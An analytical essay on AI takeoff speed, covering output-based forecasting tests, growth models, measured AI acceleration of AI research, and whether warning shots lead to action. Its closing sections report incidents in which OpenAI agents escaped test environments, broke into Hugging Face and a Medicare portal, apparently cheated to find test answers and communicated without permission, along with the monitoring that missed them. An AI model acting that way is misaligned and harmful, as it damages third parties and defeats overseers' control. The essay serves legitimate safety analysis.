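The US output figure of 4.3% comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). It is an annual rate, so the economy grew by about 1.1% during those three months. At 4.3% a year, output would double in about 16 years, but one quarter's growth is a poor guide to the next quarter's. The bureau's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), published in April, reports growth of 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5% in the fourth.

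Some of the growth also came from building AI rather than from work that AI did. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that business spending on equipment rose at an annual rate of 21.8%, and links the stronger growth estimate mostly to AI. A new data centre adds to output even if the AI inside it never makes anyone more productive.

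Productivity, or output per hour of work, is therefore a better place to look for AI's effects. It grew 2.1% in the latest year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Growth has been faster than in the 2010s, but the latest year was no better than the recent average.

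Slow adoption probably explains part of this. The Straits Times reports on an OECD survey that found that fewer than 10% of individuals used AI for work every day, and that most firms that had adopted AI had not reorganised their work around it.

These figures support part of Kokotajlo's argument, because they show that AI can become very capable without immediately causing a boom. They don't show whether the boom or the point of no return will come first. The OECD's chief economist warned that rapidly improving models could make cyberattacks more sophisticated, so some dangers may grow faster than the economic benefits.

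Nor do the figures show that growth will stay low. It might, as one side argues in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, because electricity, modern chemistry and computers all transformed life while US growth stayed at around 2% a year. But ordinary growth is also what people would see a few years before a gradual takeoff. Take the simple model from *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, with AI output tripling every year. If human output grows by 3% a year and AI output starts at 0.5% of it, the total grows like this:

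| Year | AI output at the start, as a share of human output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 3 | 4% | 11% |
| 4 | 12% | 25% |
| 5 | 36% | 55% |
| 6 | 105% | 104% |

Output more than doubles in years 2 to 5, so this is a gradual takeoff. But growth in the first year is only one percentage point above normal, which a statistician could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. A forecaster in 2026 can rule out a boom that has already started, but not one that starts in 2028.

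### The case for using output

Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return when he and Kokotajlo discussed the essay. Kokotajlo reports in his review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that Christiano thought AI would greatly shorten product development time, so companies could put a system to work in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. In his 2018 essay, Christiano had argued that current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so AI in between should take an intermediate time.

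Christiano also expected output to track military power. States that can build more factories and chips can build more weapons, and an AI that meant to defeat them by force would need many of the same things. The argument is weaker against Kokotajlo's scenarios of persuasion and political influence, which require far less industry.

Another advantage is that official statisticians publish output figures, and one company would find it very hard to fake them. For the third quarter of 2026, they also added up what the US economy earned, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that this measure grew by 4.4%, close to the 4.3% for output. The output figure had been 3.4% a month earlier, and much of the revision came from new data on software prices. An error of that size could not make 3% growth look like 19%. Outsiders have no comparable check on what a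 laboratory's best unreleased model can do.

Kokotajlo answers that a vague definition of the right thing is better than a precise definition of the wrong one. That is reasonable advice for someone planning safety work, but less helpful for someone running a forecasting contest, who has to decide which forecasts were right.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some growth should come first. He replies that a boom might require AI to automate about 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might also have the skills for at least one route to a point of no return.

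The strength of this reply depends on how many routes there are and how many skills each requires. As a rough illustration, suppose AI has a random 30% of all skills and there are 20 separate routes. If each route requires three skills, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − 0.3³)^20, or 42%. If each requires five, the chance is 5%. But AI doesn't acquire skills at random, and developers are likely to work first on those that earn money, which favours Christiano's view.

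Christiano accepted that some delays could make takeoff sudden. He told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day become willing. Hoarding or strict regulation could therefore produce the jump he otherwise thinks unlikely.

### Output after a catastrophe

Some forecasting questions define the catastrophe itself in terms of output. For its 2023 project with sceptics and people concerned about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Collapse meant that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

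The institute had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but could not find a satisfactory way to judge whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Its concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

One critic thought this definition would capture only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover, because they expected the economy to boom afterward and whoever was in power to keep some people alive. For example, AI systems might kill billions of people and take permanent control of nearly all resources, while two million survivors lived in a small protected territory. Output would soar and the population would stay above a million, so this would not count as an existential catastrophe. A forecaster who agreed with the critic and thought an existential catastrophe from AI takeover was 40% likely would have to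 answer about 10%.

The institute also asked for the chance that more than 60% of people would die within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median answer was 32%, above its 20% for existential catastrophe. The group evidently thought that AI could kill most of humanity without causing extinction or a permanent collapse.

The critic suggested asking whether AI systems control enough resources and power that they could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. The institute's staff thought this approach was promising. That level of control would be harder to judge than world output, but an economic boom would not hide it.

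### Other measures of takeoff

Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI companies is a much better measure than world output, though still not a great one. Investors can respond to a new capability long before it affects growth. But share prices also depend on interest rates and on how investors feel about the future, and Khaleej Times described an AI-led selloff in November 2026. A forecaster who used share prices would be conditioning partly on other people's forecasts.

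Tom Davidson's takeoff model for Open Philanthropy measures the time between when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and when it could do practically all of them. Because both dates depend on what AI could do, slow adoption and regulation do not directly delay them. Davidson's best guess was that full automation requires 10,000 times as much effective computing power for training as the 20% level, where "effective" means adjusted for better algorithms. The transition would take four years if effective computing power grew tenfold each year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold each year.

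Bostrom's older measure covers the period from human-level AI to superintelligence, which starts roughly where Davidson's measure ends. Davidson thinks the more important disagreement is about the earlier period, when AI is already having a huge impact but is still below human level. In the 2021 debate, Christiano proposed watching for the time when AI doubles the overall pace of AI research, after allowing for every bottleneck.

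| Measure | How the forecast question would change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| World output | How likely is catastrophe if output doubles in one year without an earlier four-year doubling? | The point of no return may come first |
| Partial to full automation | How likely is catastrophe if AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in under a year? | Someone has to judge what AI could do |
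| AGI to superintelligence | How likely is catastrophe if superintelligence follows AGI within a year? | People dispute both dates, and the run-up to AGI is left out |
| Kokotajlo's five conditions | How likely is catastrophe if there are warning shots and several leading projects? | People may not recognise the crucial period until it is over |

The same future can be fast on one measure and slow on another. AI might go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them in one year. A chip shortage might then delay superintelligence for six years, while world output doubles over four years. Researchers would have very little time to study systems just below human level, but plenty to study systems at that level. Christiano's test would classify this as a gradual takeoff and would not register the one-year jump.

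A more direct measure could also reveal a larger difference in risk. Suppose the risk is 50% if capabilities jump and 25% if they improve smoothly, the two cases are equally likely, and the growth test identifies the right one 70% of the time. The risk is then 42.5% in takeoffs that the test labels fast (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25%) and 32.5% in those it labels gradual, a difference of 10 percentage points rather than the true 25.

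The ten-point gap in the 2020 poll could understate the difference in risk in this way, but only if respondents based their answers on output. Their answers to the misworded questions suggest that many did not. If they were already thinking about a jump in capability, the gap needs no such correction.

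## How abrupt the change is likely to be

Even a very dangerous fast takeoff adds little to the total risk if it's very unlikely. The most direct forecasts of its likelihood come from Metaculus, which has asked about Christiano's test since March 2018. In April 2025, 221 people answering Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) gave a 57% chance that a four-year doubling of world output would come before the first one-year doubling, and the figure was the same that September. A smaller group gave 61% on Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), which applies the same test to slower growth.

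| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | 57% | 222 | September 2025 |
| Eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling | 61% | 45 | September 2025 |
| Four-year doubling before 2050 | 43% | 92 | October 2025 |

The last question is Metaculus's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020). In December 2024, the 91 people who had answered it gave only 34%. Just one more person had joined by the following October, so most of the rise probably came from people revising their answers.

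These forecasts imply rough probabilities for the three branches. A growing economy that doubles in one year also doubles within four, so the 43% covers both gradual and fast takeoff before 2050. The 57% for gradual takeoff is larger than that, so forecasters probably assumed that one of the two doublings would happen. If so, they gave a gradual takeoff before 2050 a chance of about 25% (0.57 × 43%), a fast one about 18%, and neither about 57% (100% − 43%).

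### Christiano's revised estimate

Christiano gave fast takeoff about a 30% chance when he proposed his test in 2018. He raised this to 40–50% in his later reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. That reply uses a simple model that adds AI output to human output. In the model, takeoff is gradual if AI output grows no more than about threefold a year, but he thought it was already growing faster.

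He still thought the sudden change Yudkowsky imagines was unlikely, giving it 10 to 20% in 2021 and less than 10% by the time of the reply. By then, he assigned almost all of his probability for fast takeoff to futures close to the dividing line between fast and gradual, in which output grows unusually quickly for several years but doesn't quite double.

Someone who agreed with him could come to think that fast takeoff is both more likely and less dangerous. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 60% in a sudden leap and 35% in any other fast takeoff. If they initially gave fast takeoff a 30% probability, including 15 percentage points for sudden leaps, the average risk in a fast takeoff would be 47.5%. If they then raised the probability of fast takeoff to 45% but lowered the share for sudden leaps to 10 points, the average risk would fall to about 41%.

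The simple model also leaves out the extra output that people and AI can produce by working together. AI is good at short tasks while people are still better at long ones, and Christiano gave perhaps a 30% chance that this difference alone would make takeoff clearly gradual. A critic replied that the difference hardly matters, because people would slow the joint work so much that most of the gains would come only once AI could work without them.

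Revenue gives some idea of how fast AI output is growing. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. If AI output kept growing at one of these rates while human output grew by 3% a year, Christiano's model would give the following results.

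| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, as a share of human output | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 81% | 102% | gradual, only just |
| 4.7-fold | 36% | 53% | fast |
| 8-fold | 16% | 31% | fast |

Recent revenue growth therefore points towards a fast takeoff, but it's weak evidence. The model's input is the growth rate when AI rivals human work, and an industry usually grows more slowly as it gets larger.

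### What growth models imply

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson concluded that AI could plausibly push growth in world output above 30% a year this century. For most of history, more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. This feedback loop ended when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it, because companies can spend their income on chips that run more AI workers.

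A stripped-down version of the argument shows how abrupt such growth would be. Let X be the stock of machines, including the chips that run AI workers, and let A be the level of technology. If machines can do every job, output is Y = AX. A fixed share s of output goes into building more machines, and another share goes into research:

growth rate of X = sA

growth rate of A = cY/A^θ

Here c sets the pace of research and θ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Over time the two growth rates settle into a constant ratio, which requires X to rise in proportion to A^θ. Output is then proportional to A^(1+θ), and its growth rate is proportional to A, and therefore to Y^(1/(1+θ)).

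This is the hyperbolic curve from the discussion of Christiano's test, with b equal to 1/(1+θ). If ideas get harder to find, θ is positive and b is less than 1, well below the value of 2 at which takeoff becomes fast. With θ at 1, successive doublings take 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 and 1 years. An economy in which AI already does all the work therefore accelerates gradually. For takeoff to be fast, growth has to jump earlier, while AI is replacing human workers.

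Davidson's 2023 model covers that transition. In the model, spending on computing power, the amount of computing each dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms determine how capable AI is and what share of tasks it can do. Each newly automated task raises economic output, which pays for more computing. It also speeds up research on chips and algorithms, which improves the next AI. The model projects the share of tasks AI can do and the size of the economy year by year.

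As Astral Codex Ten summarises the result, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. Davidson's own probabilities, which assume that AGI arrives by 2100, are wide:

| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% |
| 3 months to 1 year | about 15% |
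| 1 to 3 years | about 25% |
| 3 to 10 years | about 30% |
| Over 10 years | about 20% |

He called these numbers unstable, especially the first. He gives so much weight to short transitions partly because he expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the rest of the economy. In half of his distribution the transition takes less than three years, too little time for a complete four-year doubling. Takeoff could still be gradual in those cases if growth had picked up before AI could do a fifth of all tasks, or if businesses took years to use what AI could do.

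Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's 2024 review of the arguments for and against growth about ten times faster than today's gives three reasons to expect it. AI workers would restore the old feedback between output and ideas, companies could build those workers much faster than human populations grow, and automating many jobs quickly would raise output sharply even without new inventions. Only the last produces a sudden jump, and the size of that jump depends on how quickly automation happens.

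They also consider nine objections, including regulation, scarce physical inputs and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They think most of these are unlikely to prevent explosive growth on their own, though several leave them quite uncertain. They estimate a roughly 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour (cited in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

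### An explosion in software alone

The most abrupt scenarios can begin without new factories, because AI systems could improve their own algorithms on existing chips. The research organisation Forethought has studied whether this progress would speed up or die out. The answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the time needed for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, depends heavily on r.

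| r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 12 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 26 months |
| 2 | 20 months |

Researchers have to estimate r from a period when companies were also buying far more computing power, which could make their estimates too high. Some new algorithms give large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Part of that gain depends on the extra computing power, which would not be available in an explosion driven by software alone.

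Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure progress every few months, in which case computing power grows little between measurements and inflates each one only slightly. He asks companies to publish the data that would show whether he's right. Even a modest correction could matter, since a fall in r from 1.5 to 0.8 would stretch two years into twelve.

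### What economists expect

Economists mostly expect a much less dramatic change. In a March 2026 study, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts are about 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

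The average economist gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, so doubts about AI don't explain their forecast. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most tasks and does years of research in months or days.

Even in the rapid scenario, the experts expected growth of only about 4% a year by 2050, and the economists 3.5%. At 4%, output doubles in about 18 years. They expected employment to change more, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55%. They attributed about half of that fall, or ten million jobs, to AI.

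If the world followed the same path as the United States, these forecasts would put the rapid scenario in the no-boom branch. But they are medians, so they would look the same even if a third of respondents expected explosive growth. The range of outcomes the economists thought plausible was much wider in the rapid scenario. The survey defined its scenarios by what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, and told respondents that regulation or social norms might delay its use. Economists who expected growth to stay low mentioned such delays, along with ageing populations, infrastructure and the slow effects of earlier technologies.

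Published economic models differ even more. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI, close to the 19% needed for a four-year doubling. Acemoglu assumes AI can profitably do only a small share of tasks, while Korinek assumes it can do nearly all of them.

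When Karger and colleagues broke down experts' disagreement about growth, they found that most of it came from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. A forecaster could therefore be certain that AI will surpass people by 2030 and still have little idea which doubling will come first.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

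By late 2026 there was direct evidence about the feedback that Davidson's models assume. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80% of this acceleration, and faster growth in computing power didn't explain it.

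Allowing for problems with the scores, METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow during METR's comparison period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

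Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these quick, informal answers little weight. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up by much less, because research also includes work that AI does badly and experiments that take time to run. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and everything else takes as long as before, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

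| Share of research work AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Steady progress in automating research can produce an abrupt change in its speed. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed, but going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. However, if experiments always take a tenth of the original time, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

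OpenAI's figures suggest that a lot of work still needs people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that AI agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. In October, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

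In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasters have relied too much on tidy benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or the usual extrapolations would predict. Models also did poorly in an earlier METR test, which gave six of them up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The best model achieved a speedup of about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, while people spent roughly $2,500 on each 1%. But that test used older models than the ones behind Anthropic's acceleration.

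Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. But in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

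### A feedback loop or a one-off gain

Anthropic's acceleration might have a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. A comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because AI agents weren't yet good enough, so Anthropic's could be the same one-off gain.

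A feedback loop should keep raising the rate of progress, whereas a one-off gain raises it once. So far the scores fit either explanation. METR had internal evidence that AI was responsible, but most of it is not public.

The same question arises about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November OpenAI published figures on how badly its models since GPT-3.5 predict code they haven't seen, a measure called loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

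According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months at the recent rate, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though it says AI helped design its newest models. gw (2026) similarly suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of about 0.06 a year. If gw is right, the rate should drop back towards roughly that average once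 OpenAI has caught up.

The sevenfold figure also exaggerates how much progress has accelerated overall. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Models still improved enormously in those years because of later stages of training, whose effects loss does not capture. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives researchers a second company's curve to check.

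### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher

METR's findings changed some forecasts a great deal. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. METR then estimated that progress had doubled in speed and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the change, which implies an AI speedup of about 1.7 times (2^0.8).

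On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. A speed-up of 1.7 times is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

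Their methods give a fairly wide range of dates. Simple extrapolations of recent trends give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the speed-up of 1.7 times, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because that implied slower growth. All of these dates depend heavily on METR's estimate for one company. If the true speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

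In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi was surprised that METR's findings had surprised anyone. But careful forecasters had expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Their mistake is some evidence for a more abrupt takeoff, since it suggests people can miss an acceleration until it's well under way.

### Why an early arrival favours a fast takeoff

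These forecasts are not about world output, but an early date for superhuman AI makes a gradual takeoff harder to achieve, because world output must first complete a four-year doubling. Growth in 2025 and 2026 has contributed only about 7% towards one.

| First one-year doubling begins | Growth needed beforehand for a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| Start of 2030 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
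| Start of 2031 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

The OECD forecasts 3.3% growth in 2027. If that is right and a one-year doubling of output begins in 2029, takeoff could be gradual only if output grew by 81% in 2028. So if superhuman AI arrives in 2027 and explosive growth begins within a year or two, takeoff will almost certainly be fast. It can still be gradual if chips, factories and regulation delay the boom until the 2030s.

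*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the argument that a slow, continuous takeoff in capability is more likely if AGI comes soon. If AGI arrives while computing power is still scarce, companies have to build more chips before they can run many copies of it, which avoids the hardware overhang that a long wait could create. An early arrival could therefore make progress at the laboratories smoother, even though it also makes a fast doubling of economic output more likely.

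### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Growth figures would give the clearest sign of a gradual takeoff. If world output grew by about 6% in 2027 and 11% in 2028, that would be close to what Christiano's simple model predicts when AI output triples each year. A return to 3% growth in both years would not rule out any of the three branches, since a gradual takeoff could start later.

Evidence about AI itself will probably come sooner.

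| Observation by the end of 2028 | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| AI revenue reaches trillions of dollars while people still do much of AI research | Gradual takeoff |
| A superhuman AI researcher arrives while world output grows by 3% | Fast takeoff or no boom |
| Companies keep their best models to themselves, and those models pull far ahead of the ones they sell | Fast takeoff |
| Anthropic's progress continues at about twice its old rate and the fall in OpenAI's loss slows | A one-off gain, and so a less abrupt rise in capability |
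| Progress reaches four or five times its old rate without faster growth in computing power | A feedback loop, and so a more abrupt rise in capability |

Much of the acceleration METR measured comes from unreleased models, so outsiders who saw only public models could have missed it. If the gap between private and public models grew from months to years of progress, even gradual improvement inside a laboratory would look like a jump to everyone else.

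If a superhuman AI researcher appeared while economic growth was still ordinary, a forecaster should think a fast takeoff much more likely, but she would still be uncertain. Suppose she starts with the Metaculus figures of 25% for a gradual takeoff before 2050, 18% for a fast one and 57% for neither. Suppose she also thinks the chance of seeing this combination by the end of 2028 is 10% if takeoff will be gradual, 40% if it will be fast and 5% if neither will happen before 2050. After seeing it, she should give a fast takeoff 57%, a gradual one 20% and neither 23%.

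## Whether warning time gets used

A gradual takeoff is safer largely because it gives AI systems time to fail in ways that people can survive and learn from. A sudden jump could skip those failures, and the slow loss of control that Christiano and Critch describe might never include one that everybody recognises. Even a visible failure makes later systems safer only if a chain of events follows:

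1. An AI system fails and does limited harm.
2. Someone detects the failure.
3. They disclose it to the people who need to know.
4. Those people work out correctly what went wrong.
5. Developers or governments change what they do.
6. The change still works on stronger systems.

If one such failure happens each year, people get one warning in a one-year takeoff and four in a four-year takeoff. The chance that a given failure leads to a lasting fix is the product of the chances of the five steps after it.

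| Chance that each later step succeeds | Lasting fix after one failure | Lasting fix after four failures | Gain from three more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 97% | 38 points |
| 70% | 17% | 52% | 35 points |
| 50% | 3% | 12% | 9 points |
| 90%, but only 10% for a change in behaviour | 7% | 24% | 17 points |

Extra time helps a lot when every step usually succeeds, but little when each has only a 50% chance of success. One weak step is enough to remove more than half of the benefit. The table also assumes that each failure gives governments an independent chance to act, but if they ignore every warning for the same reason, a fourth will achieve no more than the first.

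### Soares and his critics

Early writing on AI safety often assumed that things would go from apparently fine to hopeless too quickly for useful warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this now looks less likely, partly because AI's abilities are so uneven, and that almost nobody is planning what to do when a warning comes. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that catching a model clearly trying to defeat its developer's security and escape would be persuasive, because it would show great ability and bad intentions. Seeing a model sometimes write insecure code, or discuss escape when prompted, probably wouldn't persuade many people.

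Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated COVID as a practice run. The pandemic had cost trillions of dollars and, by his count, killed tens of millions of people. He thought governments should at least be able to respond by agreeing to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Few people had much money at stake in the research, and governments often funded it themselves. Yet governments were not close to a global ban, and the US government was still funding the work. Soares expected governments to do even worse with AI, because AI companies have far more to lose from restrictions and the argument that AI is dangerous is more abstract.

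He had some sympathy for the hopeful reply that advisers who worry about such risks will become more senior and get more done next time. But he asked why they would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021. If takeoff starts in the late 2020s, they won't have twenty years to become more senior.

Commenters on his essay listed cases of strong government action, including the response to 9/11, the repair of the Y2K computer bug and the tracking of asteroids. One thought that how governments respond depends on whether the harm is sudden, whether it threatens decision-makers personally and whether workable options already exist. Another pointed out that a warning might prompt the leading AI companies to slow down without any new law. A defender of Soares answered that AGI is a much harder problem than any of the cases listed, so governments would have to perform better than they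 ever have.

A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Gwern, a writer on AI, who argued that whether an event is a warning shot is a matter of interpretation. Where some people see a warning, others can see a minor bug that somebody has already patched. A warning could also backfire by convincing governments that AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

### OpenAI's intrusions

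In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. No one had told them to do this.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this behaviour was, and testing resumed. The intrusion into Hugging Face began around 10 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, an alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*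 that OpenAI instead learned of the hack only when Hugging Face told it.

Detection failed even though OpenAI was already using software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It wasn't using the software on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

The company called the intrusion a "warning shot", although Gwern's argument would lead one to expect a dismissal. It blamed the agents' tendency to cheat, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and willingness to adopt one another's goals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what changed in August. OpenAI had paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on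 hold. It extended monitoring to far more of its training and testing, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

OpenAI had never paused development over safety before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But the company told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion. It had also decided that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the intrusion, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, which required a pause under its own rules. The pause therefore shows that an advance commitment can work, but it is weaker evidence that the intrusion changed the company's behaviour.

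Companies can also loosen such commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that nothing guaranteed either company would take enough time in future. Astra was OpenAI's flagship model by mid-October, ten weeks after the company flagged the risk.

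The new safeguards didn't prevent another escape. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had resumed by 24 October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Disclosure was much slower in Australia. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff didn't see the message until the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email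 was sent. OpenAI said it had been checking the facts between discovery and notification, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the company later accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

### Anthropic's intrusions

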